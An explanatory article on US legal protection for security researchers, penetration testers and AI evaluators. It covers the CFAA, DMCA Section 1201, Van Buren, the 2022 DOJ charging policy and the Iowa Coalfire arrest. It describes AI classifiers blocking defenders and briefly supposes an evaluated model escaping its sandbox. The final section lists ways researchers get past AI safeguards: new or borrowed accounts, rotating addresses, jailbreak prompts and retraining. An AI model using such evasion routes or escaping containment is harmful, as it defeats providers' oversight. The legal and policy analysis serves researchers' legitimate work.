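# Legal protection for defenders and red teamers who use AI on exploit code and attack data

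## Who does this work and which laws can reach them

Security researchers are protected by statutes, exemptions, government policies and private promises that shield people who test and defend computers from the penalties for attacking them. In the United States, most of these protections developed around two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main federal anti-hacking statute. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security workers now do much of their work with AI models, and the companies that run those models decide which security requests to answer, so a defender whose work is clearly legal may still get no help from the model.

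An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that makes use of a security flaw. An intruder runs it to break into a computer, and the owner of the same kind of computer can run identical code to check that a patch works. The two uses differ in purpose and in authorization, meaning permission to access or test a computer from someone entitled to give it, and neither appears in the code. The same is true of attack artifacts, which are the commands, malware and logs that an intruder leaves behind or a defender captures.

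Police, like software, can have trouble telling defenders from criminals. In 2020 guidance for companies that gather intelligence on criminal forums, the U.S. Department of Justice warned that investigators "may be unable to readily distinguish between criminals and innocent parties". It advised these companies to record what their staff do and why, and to get to know the local FBI office before anything goes wrong. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* raises a similar concern for lawmakers, that a rule protecting honest researchers could also give malicious ones a defense. Anthropic faced the same problem when it decided what its AI model Claude Fable 5 should block. It wrote that context separates legitimate penetration testing and exploit development from harmful uses: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

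### Three people at work

An incident responder investigates and contains intrusions. The responder may give an AI model thousands of lines of captured attacker commands, containing malicious code and stolen passwords, to work out what happened and in what order. This work attacks nobody, but when the AI platform Hugging Face tried it after a break-in, the commercial models' safety systems blocked the requests, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

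Clients pay penetration testers to attack computer systems. The client signs a scope, a document that lists which systems the tester may attack and by what means, and the tester uses an AI model to write exploits and suggest the next step. The work looks like a crime to anyone who has not seen the scope.

An evaluator measures what an AI model can do, in this case how well it can hack. Evaluators usually have the model attack a practice target with known flaws and record how far it gets. They want the model to attack as hard as it can, so the target has to be sealed off from real systems. Anthropic now requires organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use isolated environments without internet access by default, and to verify the isolation before each evaluation, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

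### Four acts that can cause legal trouble

Park and Albert (2024) point out in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* that the risky part of a project is often a mundane detail of how someone did it. It helps to consider each act separately, because a different law or contract governs each one.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) governs access to computers. Its broadest provision, as published on govinfo, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information from a protected computer. Protected computers include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers nearly everything online. Another provision applies to anyone who intentionally causes damage without authorization by knowingly sending code or commands.

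A first offense under the access provision ordinarily carries up to one year in prison. Several circumstances raise the maximum to five years, including acting for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which might apply to a paid tester who knowingly went outside the scope of the test. People who suffer damage or loss can also sue, typically by showing at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Most states also have their own computer-crime laws.

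The CFAA threatens much defensive work less than its wording suggests. Park and Albert explain that research on one's own devices generally does not violate it, and neither does studying malware or testing an attack in artificial conditions. The legal risk begins when the attack affects live systems or people. A responder reading logs on the employer's own machines therefore faces little risk, and so does an evaluator whose practice network stays sealed. If the model escapes that network and breaks into a stranger's server, the evaluator is in a much weaker position, because the question becomes whether they "intentionally" accessed the server.

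A penetration tester's legal position depends on the agreed scope of the work and on who signed the agreement. A client may hold equipment that someone else legally owns, and Park and Albert note that courts have not settled whose permission counts in that case. They advise getting written permission from the actual owner of every resource the work may involve.

**Breaking a digital lock** falls under Section 1201, which forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*). Circumventing includes decrypting, bypassing or disabling the measure without the copyright owner's authority. Software is copyrighted, so the lock on a camera's or a car's internal code can qualify.

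In Park and Albert's example of a home alarm, a researcher who watches the messages between a window sensor and the control box, and works out how they function, has not circumvented anything. Reprogramming the sensor to skip its security checks may count as circumvention. Most courts say circumvention can violate Section 1201 even if the researcher's use of the software would otherwise be lawful. Section 1201 also complicates the tester's signed scope, because the client owns the device but the manufacturer usually owns the copyright in its software, and the client's signature does not give the tester the manufacturer's permission.

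Contract law, which varies by state, governs breaches of terms of service. Many software licenses forbid reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works), and AI companies' terms restrict what users may ask a model to do. Damages for a small breach would usually be small, so a company is more likely to close the account than to sue.

Researchers nonetheless worry more about contracts than about the famous statutes. In *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) studied 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had experience of legal risk, covering 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support such researchers. Participants named contract law by far the most often, followed by the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park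 and Thomas, 2026). Some had dropped projects or kept quiet about flaws they had found. The study cannot show how common this is, because everyone in the researcher group had already run into legal risk. Of the four acts, the one governed by contract is the most likely to involve all three people above, because anyone who uses a hosted model does so on the provider's terms.

**Making, holding or passing on an attack tool.** Here there is no single governing law, and several statutes each cover a piece:

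- Section 1201 has a separate ban on making or distributing tools designed primarily to break access locks. Park and Albert think it could arguably extend to Metasploit and Kali Linux, two standard kits for penetration testing, though no court has tested the idea.
- The CFAA punishes trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud.
- The federal aiding-and-abetting statute covers a person who hands over a tool or advice in order to help someone else's crime.

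Publishing code is safer than this list might suggest. The First Amendment protects it in many circumstances, including when the code illustrates a security flaw, and prosecutors are unlikely to prosecute the developer of a tool with many realistic uses. The risk grows the more specifically someone intends the code for crime. These rules don't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code, so the law treats a tester who has a model produce an exploit as having made it.

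Whether it is illegal to hold stolen material also depends mostly on intent. The Department of Justice guidance covers the case of a company that buys back its own stolen data and finds other victims' records mixed in. It advises the company to promptly set those records aside, stop reading them, and tell the police or the owners. An incident responder who finds another company's passwords in an attacker's logs is in a similar position, and taking the same steps would be reasonable evidence of good intent.

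### What protection can consist of, and whom it binds

Defenders and red teamers have the strongest protection when a statute defines the offense so that it excludes their work. The CFAA does this by making access "without authorization" part of the offense, so a tester who has valid permission and stays within its scope has not committed it. This protects the tester against both federal prosecutors and private plaintiffs. The CFAA also exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Section 1201 has a similar exemption that expressly covers people working under a government contract. The CFAA's exemption does not mention contractors, which could matter to an outside evaluator hired by a government.

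A statutory defense applies later in the process, when a defendant whose conduct fits the general ban points to a provision that excuses it. Section 1201 has one for security testing. It requires authorization from the computer's owner or operator, a sole purpose of good-faith testing, investigation or repair, and no violation of other laws, including the CFAA. Courts must apply it against both prosecutors and plaintiffs, but a defendant may have to go to court to benefit from it, and few have tried. Park and Albert found no case where one of Section 1201's permanent exemptions had succeeded as a defense.

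Regulators can also make exemptions where Congress lets them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* describes two kinds of exemptions from the ban on breaking access locks, permanent ones and those made in a rulemaking that the Librarian of Congress holds every three years, on the recommendation of the head of the Copyright Office. An exemption made in the rulemaking has the force of law against both the government and private plaintiffs, but it lapses unless the Librarian renews it. Section 1201 also bars its use as a defense to anything except the ban on breaking access locks. A researcher with an exemption may therefore break the lock, but the exemption doesn't protect them from liability for distributing the tool that does so or from liability under the CFAA.

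A prosecutor's policy offers even weaker protection. Under the Department of Justice's 2022 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act policy, federal prosecutors should decline cases against good-faith security research, but by its own terms the policy creates no right anyone can enforce in court. It does not bind judges or state prosecutors and, according to an analysis on Mondaq, has no effect on civil suits.

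The last protection is a safe harbor, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its testing rules. It binds only the company that made it, so a prosecutor can ignore it, as can another company whose server the researcher touched during testing. Park and Albert warn that a company can still sue if it hasn't made this commitment explicitly, though researchers sometimes assume that any program paying rewards for reported flaws includes it. A promise that also grants permission to test protects researchers more, because permission from the system's owner is authorization, which takes the access outside the CFAA.

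### Liability and access

These protections all limit what a prosecutor or plaintiff can do to someone. But neither the CFAA nor Section 1201 requires an AI company to answer a request, even when the work behind it is lawful.

When an AI model won't help with this work, the usual cause is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. The signed agreement on what a tester may test is outside the conversation, and a claim of authorization in the request is easy to fake. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block penetration testing and exploit development until it had better ways to restrict them to "known good actors". It listed log analysis, incident response and malware analysis as benign uses that its classifiers should allow. But it also deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin, so requests for these benign uses may still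 be blocked.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguished two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts or otherwise shut them out. A company can offer the first without the second, and they argued that researchers need both. They were writing about people who test AI models for faults, but the distinction applies equally to incident responders and penetration testers, whose accounts can be blocked even when their work is entirely legal.

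AI companies have begun to grant access selectively. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, relaxes the blocks for security workers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. One tier covers incident response, and a higher tier covers penetration testing. This access is a private grant, which Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

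Such a grant does not protect the tester legally either. Anthropic can let a tester use its model, but it cannot authorize an attack on a hospital's network, and the program requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance. A tester can avoid the provider's classifier by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, but the CFAA still applies to what the tester does with it.

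## The CFAA and the 2022 policy on charging security researchers

The CFAA applies to security researchers whatever tools they use, and a person can violate it without meaning any harm. The four offenses that matter most to researchers differ mainly in what the person must have known or intended, according to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

| Offense | Required state of mind | Usual maximum for a first offense |
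|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access | Intends the unauthorized access | One year, or five in aggravated cases |
| Damaging a computer by sending it code or commands | Knowingly sends the code and intends the damage | Ten years if a listed harm results, otherwise one |
| Recklessly causing damage through access without authorization | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage | Five years if a listed harm results, otherwise one |
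| Causing damage and loss through access without authorization | Intends the access, with no further intent required | One year |

The harms listed in the CFAA include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, interference with medical care, physical injury, and damage to ten or more computers.

Researchers are most likely to run into the ban on obtaining information. Suppose someone logs in to a stranger's server with a factory-default password, reads one file to confirm the problem and tells the owner. They have intentionally accessed the server and obtained information from it. A prosecutor would not have to prove that they damaged anything or wanted to.

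The CFAA defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, so a test that crashes a server could count. If the researcher had no permission to be on the server, they can be guilty even if the crash was an accident. The ban on sending damaging code also applies to people who have permission to use the computer, such as a penetration tester whose client allowed them into its network but didn't allow them to knock it offline. But the tester commits this offense only if they intend the damage. The CFAA also punishes attempts, so an exploit that fails can still lead to charges.

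A private plaintiff has two years to sue for compensation or a court order, and must prove the violation, including the required state of mind. The loss that counts toward the $5,000 threshold includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage. A company that pays investigators to find out what a researcher saw might therefore reach $5,000 even if the researcher changed nothing. In 2021 the Supreme Court suggested that loss should mean technological harm, such as corrupted files, but not all lower courts have followed.

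### Disputes with researchers and the *Van Buren* decision

The CFAA does not define "authorization". Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer-crime prosecutor, described the concept as "largely up for grabs" before 2021. According to his *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021), unauthorized access could have meant hacking in, violating terms of service, or just visiting a computer in a way its owner wouldn't like.

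Researchers had reason to worry about the broader readings. In 2008 the MBTA, Boston's transit agency, went to court over a conference talk that MIT students planned to give on flaws in its fare cards. The court barred the students from speaking until the conference was over, according to the class notes *CFAA, DMCA, and Security Research* (2021). In a later case, *Sandvig*, social scientists sued the Department of Justice on First Amendment grounds because they feared prosecution for their research. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) reported that in September 2020 more than 75 security researchers signed a letter urging the Supreme Court not to read the CFAA in a way that would make valuable security research a crime.

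The case before the Court, *Van Buren v. United States*, involved Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who had used his valid login to a law enforcement database to look up license plate information for money. His department allowed him to use the database only for police work. The Court had to decide whether he had exceeded his authorized access by using it for something else.

Appeals courts had disagreed for years about whether a forbidden purpose could make access unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) lists four federal circuits that took the broad view that it could, and three that took the narrow view that it could not. Someone who used a valid login for a forbidden purpose might have committed a federal crime in Boston but not in San Francisco.

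On June 3, 2021, the Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three. Much of the argument was about the word "so". The CFAA says that people exceed authorized access when they obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" as "in those circumstances", which would have included every limit in an employer's policy or a website's terms. The majority read it as "by using a computer the person may access". Under the majority's reading, an employee can violate the CFAA by opening a folder that is off limits to them, but not by opening a permitted folder for a bad reason.

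Justice Thomas argued in dissent that permission to use property normally depends on the purpose. Someone allowed onto land for one purpose trespasses by entering for another, and the dissenters saw no reason to treat a computer differently.

The majority called its test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it. But it did not say what counts as a gate. In footnote 8 it declined to decide whether only technical barriers matter or whether contracts and policies can also close a gate. The Congressional Research Service described three ways to read the footnote:

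- A contract might count if it puts certain information completely off limits, such as a policy that bans employees from ever opening the "games" folder on their computers.
- The test might be mostly technical, with written rules helping to show what a barrier means. A password may not restrict much if the company shares it and lets people use it.
- A company might be able to withdraw permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter, even if it adds no technical barrier.

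Kerr favored a test based on authentication, such as a password check, and footnote 9 of the opinion seems to support that test. He thought the Court had left lower courts to distinguish real barriers from "speed bumps".

*Van Buren* helps researchers who break rules about how to use a service, for example by collecting public data for a purpose its terms forbid. It offers much less help to researchers who test whether they can break into a system. Someone who uses an exploit to get past a login page on a stranger's server has accessed it without authorization under almost any reading of the CFAA, however good the reason. The 2022 charging policy matters most to these researchers.

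### What the 2022 policy says

The Department of Justice issued the policy on May 19, 2022. It has separate rules for the two kinds of unauthorized access. Prosecutors may bring a "without authorization" charge only if nobody entitled to give permission had authorized the defendant under any circumstances and the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Prosecution must also serve the Department's goals of promoting privacy and cybersecurity.

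The conditions for an "exceeds authorized access" charge follow *Van Buren* closely. Code or configuration must divide the computer into areas, such as files or user accounts. The defendant must have had access to some areas, entered one that was unconditionally forbidden, and known the facts that made the entry unauthorized.

These conditions do not cover the offense of damaging a computer by sending it code, but the instruction on good-faith research applies to any CFAA prosecution.

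**Declining prosecution.** The Department of Justice tells prosecutors they "should decline prosecution" if the available evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was, and was intended to be, good-faith security research. This instruction is the last of eight factors that prosecutors should consider. Others include the sensitivity of the computer and any threat to critical infrastructure. The policy does not explain how to resolve conflicts between these factors, which could arise if an honest researcher tested a live power grid. But the instruction to decline is worded more firmly than the other factors, which are only things to weigh.

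**The definition.** The Department borrowed its definition of good-faith security research from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office. It has three parts:

- The person accesses the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw.
- The person works in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public.
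- The person uses the resulting information "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them.

The difference between "solely" and "primarily" could matter in practice. A researcher who breaks in partly out of curiosity about a company's emails fails the first part. Someone who breaks in only to test a flaw can still meet the third part if the work later leads to a conference talk and new clients. The harm requirement depends on how the researcher designed the work, so an accident during a careful test need not disqualify them, but a deliberate attempt to knock a live service offline probably would.

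The policy rules out "exceeds authorized access" charges based solely on violating the terms of a web service open to the public. Its examples include lying on a dating profile and creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites. It also rejects the theory that breaking a contract automatically cancels a person's permission to use a computer.

Two exceptions apply. Prosecutors may still rely on a contract or policy that bans someone from particular files or accounts in all circumstances, like the ban on the "games" folder. And if the owner expressly withdraws permission, for example in a clear cease-and-desist letter that the person receives and understands, the Department treats later access as unauthorized. A company that dislikes a researcher's work can therefore weaken the researcher's position by sending such a letter, though the researcher could still ask prosecutors to decline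 the case as good-faith research.

Under the policy, looking for security holes in order to extort system owners "might be called 'research'" but is not in good faith. The CFAA also makes it a separate offense to threaten, with intent to extort, to damage a computer or expose information taken from it without authorization. Demanding money to keep a stolen customer list private is such a threat, but reporting a flaw and asking whether the company pays rewards is not.

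Before charging anyone under the CFAA, prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer-crime section. To proceed against its written recommendation, they must first inform the Deputy Attorney General and, for an "exceeds authorized access" charge, get the Deputy's approval. This review may be the policy's most useful protection, because specialists who know what security testing looks like see the case before anyone is charged.

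### From the 2014 policy to the current manual

The 2022 policy replaced one from 2014, which the Department at first kept internal. The Intercept reported in *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016) that the Department released the older policy in October 2016 because of the *Sandvig* lawsuit, in which the outlet's publisher was a plaintiff. *Department Releases Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters* (Dissent, 2016) reposted the accompanying statement, in which the Department stressed the need for "robust criminal enforcement" of computer-crime laws.

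By contrast, the Department of Justice presented the 2022 policy as a way to give researchers clarity. The department said the policy "for the first time" directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith research, though it added that it had never been interested in such cases. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* likewise says the change turned a longstanding informal position into policy. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* says it is unclear how much the policy would change how prosecutors handle cases. Even if it changed few decisions, it gave researchers and their lawyers a public definition of good-faith research that they could use to plan work and cite to a prosecutor.

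In May 2026, the Justice Manual, the handbook for federal prosecutors, still included the 2022 charging policy, labeled "updated May 2022". The wording matched the version the Department of Justice had issued four years earlier, except for cross-references in a passage on national security cases.

The policy creates no enforceable right. If a prosecutor charged a good-faith researcher anyway, the researcher could complain to the Department but could not use the policy as a defense in court. The Department can also rewrite the policy without Congress's approval, as it did in 2022. Because the policy does not affect civil suits, a researcher whom no federal prosecutor would charge may still be sued and have to pay for a lawyer.

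The policy does not bind state prosecutors either, and one of its eight factors is whether another jurisdiction could prosecute effectively if the federal government declines. A state can also charge a tester with something other than a computer crime, as happened in Iowa in 2019.

### The arrest of two penetration testers in Iowa

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test its defenses. Two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, were to test buildings as well as computers. They wrote in their *Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that their client had authorized physical tests at five locations.

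The two men got into the Judicial Building in Des Moines and left a business card there. On September 10 a court employee congratulated them on entering undetected, according to the plaintiffs' court filing in The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Statement of Facts* (2026). That night they went to the Dallas County Courthouse and found a door unlocked. They closed and locked it to test it, then began trying to get in.

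The testers set off an alarm. When officers responded, the testers showed their authorization papers, and the officers confirmed the job and told them they were free to go. Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived. The testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), wrote in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that Leonard spent less than a minute with them before deciding to send them to jail. Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorize such a test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

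The county charged both men with third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools. Their client, the Judicial Branch, confirmed hiring Coalfire but said it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. The county reduced the burglary charge to trespassing in October 2019 and dropped the case before a trial expected in April 2020. Business Record noted that critics blamed the sheriff's department but also faulted Coalfire's inconsistent legal documents.

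DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and Leonard. On January 21, 2026, more than six years after the arrest, the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000 to settle the lawsuit. The Judicial Branch paid nothing because state law made it immune. The settlement strongly suggests that the county did not want to defend the arrest before a jury. The testers said it confirmed that their work was authorized, but no court ruled on whether a state court system can authorize a break-in at a county building.

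The 2022 policy would not have prevented any of this, because the county charged the testers with burglary under state law. The sheriff's own signature, or a contract that plainly allowed forced entry at night, might have helped.

### How legal risk affects researchers

Much of the harm from legal risk may be less visible than arrests like this one, because researchers drop their work to avoid the risk. Park and Thomas set out to document this harm in their study. Their interviews ran from November 2024 to January 2026 and totaled 54 hours, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers. Participants described incidents going back more than three decades.

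The study uses the term "stockpiling" for researchers keeping flaws to themselves out of fear. Three participants said people had offered them "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence. Other participants lost jobs, and more than one went to prison on a conviction that a court later overturned.

Lawyers often helped. One told Pisaniello and colleagues that appearing on a client's behalf was frequently enough to make a company back down. But participants sharply distinguished their own lawyers from university lawyers, whose job is to protect the university. Those who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt safer in industry. Participants also doubted that recent improvements would last, since many rest on informal decisions or on nonbinding guidance such as the 2022 policy.

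The study is better evidence of how legal risk affects researchers than of how often it does so, partly because its participants were volunteers. In *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park had openly invited people with good or bad experiences, including any in which they "had to think seriously about legal risks". People who had never worried about the law had little reason to reply. The sample also mixes two countries and many years, so it cannot show whether American researchers became less fearful after *Van Buren* or the 2022 policy.

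For *Under Pressure* (2026), Doe and Whittaker surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, whom they recruited through their own websites and social media. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat. Among all respondents who had received one, 63% did not retract or change their work, and only 8% reported a lawsuit. Still, 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their work. The survey counted legal threats of every kind, so it does not show how many involved the CFAA.

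Other researchers may be undeterred because they never think about the law. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) found that many academics ignore legal risk or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. It also noted that consent from the research target removes most of the risk under the CFAA and fraud laws, but independent researchers often lack it.

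### Does the policy cover research done with AI?

The policy does not mention AI. Its definition of good-faith research covers the person's purpose, their care to avoid harm and their use of the results, but places no conditions on tools. A researcher who meets the definition with a hand-written script should therefore also meet it with one written by a model. This is clearest when the researcher directs the model step by step, for example by asking it to write an exploit and then running it.

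Using a model changes the evidence, because saved prompts can show that a researcher only wanted to confirm a flaw, or that they asked how to sell the data. Using a model can also create a new kind of harm, because a researcher who pastes strangers' medical records into a hosted model has shared them with another company. That makes it harder to argue that the work was designed to avoid harm to individuals.

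If the owner of the systems has agreed to let an AI agent work alone, choosing its own targets and methods within limits that a person has set, the access is authorized and the tester does not need the policy. The agreement should say that an autonomous agent may do the testing, because a client surprised by the agent could later say that it had not anticipated the tester's methods, as the client in Iowa did.

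Without the owner's permission, the researcher has to rely on the policy. A prosecutor would charge the researcher rather than the agent, and would have to consider the researcher's intent. A researcher who sends out an agent to find and report flaws intends security research, even without choosing each step. The requirement to design the work to avoid harm also suits agents fairly well, because a researcher can set limits in advance. These could include a fixed list of targets, a ban on copying or changing data, and a way to stop the agent quickly. Someone who releases an agent without such limits would struggle to meet the policy's definition of good-faith security research, even if the agent harmed nobody.

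It is less clear how to judge what the researcher knew. Under the policy, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, which they can do with warnings sent to the defendant or with security barriers. The policy does not specify whether a warning counts if only the agent reads it, but a researcher who finds the warning in the logs and lets the agent continue clearly knows about it. If the agent accesses a system outside its permitted targets, the researcher may not have intended that access.

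The definition fits evaluators less well. It requires that researchers access a system solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and that they use the results primarily to protect similar systems. An evaluator who has a model attack someone else's live server to measure the model's hacking ability is studying the model, not the server. The problem doesn't arise on a sealed practice network, because the evaluator has permission to attack everything on it.

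AI red teamers usually attack a model through their own accounts. This may break the provider's terms, but the policy rules out an "exceeds authorized access" charge based on that alone. If the provider bans them in writing and they come back under another name, the Department may treat their access as unauthorized. They would then have to argue that their work was good-faith security research, and it is uncertain whether getting a model to produce forbidden answers counts as testing "a security flaw or vulnerability".

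## DMCA section 1201: the security research exemption and the refused AI petition

The phrase "a security flaw or vulnerability" in the Justice Department's charging policy comes from the Section 1201 exemption for security research, and it may decide whether the policy covers an AI red teamer. In 2024 the Copyright Office considered a separate exemption for people who test AI models. It refused to recommend one, though some of those people welcomed its reasons.

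Besides its ban on circumvention, Section 1201 has two bans on making or distributing tools, one for tools that defeat access controls and one for tools that defeat copy controls, which stop people from reproducing a work. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or the seller markets it for circumvention.

Congress passed these bans in 1998 because digital technology let pirates distribute near-perfect copies on a vast scale, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). But the ban on circumvention applies even if no one copies anything, so it can also apply to a researcher who decrypts a camera's software to look for flaws. A plaintiff can seek damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act without proving a loss. Prosecutors can bring charges only if the person acted willfully and for commercial advantage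 or private financial gain.

### The exception for security testing

Section 1201 includes a permanent exception for security testing, but it suits consultants better than independent researchers. The tester needs permission from the computer's owner or operator, and courts must also consider how the tester used the results. It helps if the tester used them solely to improve that party's security or shared them directly with the developer. A consultant who reports privately to a client fits this easily, but the exception may not cover a researcher who buys a camera and describes its flaws at a conference to warn other owners.

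The exception's one advantage over the Librarian of Congress's temporary exemptions is that it lets people make and distribute tools for the testing it permits.

### How the rulemaking works

While Congress was drafting Section 1201, a House committee worried that a flat ban would prevent fair use (the use of copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism and research), so Congress added the rulemaking as a "fail-safe". In each three-year cycle, the Register of Copyrights gathers petitions and evidence, consults the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and then makes recommendations to the Librarian. The first rulemaking, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

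The people who want an exemption carry the burden of proof. They must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The exemption would cover at least some copyrighted works.
- The use they have in mind does not infringe copyright.
- Section 1201 is what stands in their way, rather than market trends or some other obstacle.
- The ban is harming that use, or will harm it within three years.

Petitioners do not get the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether a use is fair, and they cannot rely on "mere inconveniences" or a few individual cases. The Register accepts predictions of future harm only in extraordinary circumstances and on very strong evidence. She also weighs factors set by Congress, such as the effect of the ban on research and the effect of circumvention on the market for the works. This standard is hard to meet in a new field, where few people have had time to encounter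 the ban and document its effects.

Renewing an exemption is much easier than getting a new one. Since the 2018 cycle, the U.S. Copyright Office has let petitioners seek renewal by signing a declaration that the need continues and that the facts and law have not materially changed. The Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) describes the required showing as "minimal". Opponents can stop a quick renewal only with evidence that the earlier record is no longer reliable. But a renewal cannot change an exemption's wording, so anyone who wants broader coverage must file a new petition and meet the full burden of proof.

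### The security research exemption from 2015 to 2024

On October 28, 2015, the Library of Congress (2015) issued the rule with the first broad exemption for security research. The three rules since then have loosened the exemption or left it unchanged.

| Rule | Devices | Test conditions | Other laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Lawfully acquired consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, and implanted medical devices not in use by patients | A "controlled environment" designed to avoid harm, and a 12-month wait for everything except voting machines | The research must not violate any of them, including the CFAA |
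| 2018 | Any lawfully acquired device, or any computer or network whose owner or operator authorizes the research | An environment designed to avoid harm, with no need for it to be "controlled" | No change |
| 2021 | No change | No change | Compliance is no longer a condition, but the exemption gives no protection under other laws |
| 2024 | No change | No change | No change |

The first version of the exemption covered a researcher who took apart a car's software but not one who tested a factory controller. The U.S. Copyright Office considered security research again in its *Seventh Triennial Section 1201 Rulemaking Proceeding*, which led to a 2018 rule that removed the list of devices. The rule also helped penetration testers, because since 2018 the exemption has required authorization from the owner or operator of the computer, which a client can give even if the manufacturer holds the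 copyright in the software.

Under the condition on other laws, researchers who broke any law during a test, even one unrelated to copyright, also lost their protection under Section 1201. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021) again treated security research as a separate class, and the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2021) put the revised exemption into effect that October. Under the revised exemption, a researcher who violates the CFAA can still be prosecuted or sued for that violation, but it no longer automatically violates Section 1201 too.

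The 2024 rule renewed the exemption unchanged. The researcher must work on a "lawfully acquired device or machine", or on a computer or network "with the authorization of the owner or operator". The remaining conditions closely match the charging policy's three-part definition of good-faith research, but also bar the researcher from using or keeping the information in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

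Like those in the charging policy, these conditions don't concern the researcher's tools, so someone who owns a camera can have an AI model write the script that decrypts the camera's software. Uploading the decrypted software to a hosted model is riskier, because it gives another company a copy of the manufacturer's code.

### Why the exemption does not cover sharing tools

The Librarian cannot exempt anyone from the bans on tools, however persuasive the evidence, because Congress did not grant that power. The U.S. Copyright Office repeated this limit when it opened the current rulemaking in June 2026.

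Suppose someone lawfully breaks the lock on a thermostat they own, finds a flaw and posts the script so that others can check the result. Those people may be legally allowed to break the locks on their own thermostats, but the exemption does not protect the researcher who gave them the script. The ban on tools also covers making them, so it is unclear how safely researchers can build tools even for their own exempt work.

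Courts have enforced the ban against people who publish code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court rejected a hacker magazine publisher's First Amendment defense and upheld an order that barred the publisher from posting or linking to a program that decrypted DVDs. A researcher can reduce the risk by describing the flaw and leaving out the code that breaks the lock. Colleagues could then have an AI model rebuild the missing code, if its safety classifier does not block the request.

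### The 2024 petition on AI research

Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". The exemption would also have covered sharing findings and techniques, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

Supporters soon asked for a broader exemption that would also cover research on AI "trustworthiness", a term that included discrimination, sexual imagery, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. The supporters included HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs; the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research; OpenPolicy, a policy company; and a group of academics led by Kevin Klyman. Shayne Longpre spoke for the academics at the April 2024 hearing, alongside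 the Hacking Policy Council, OpenPolicy and the AI security company Cranium AI (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

They thought the existing exemption might not be enough because it covers only security research. A model that testers can get to discriminate by race has a serious fault, but that fault may not be a security flaw. Some of the research was closer to ordinary security work. One study in the record tested whether prompts could get models to produce 13 kinds of forbidden content, including malware and material for fraud.

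The supporters identified three sets of obstacles and described how researchers get around them:

- AI companies require accounts and suspend people who break the rules. Researchers open new accounts or borrow a colleague's.
- Companies limit how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers add delays between requests or send them from changing internet addresses.
- Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block them. Researchers write jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get past these safeguards, or retrain the model on new examples.

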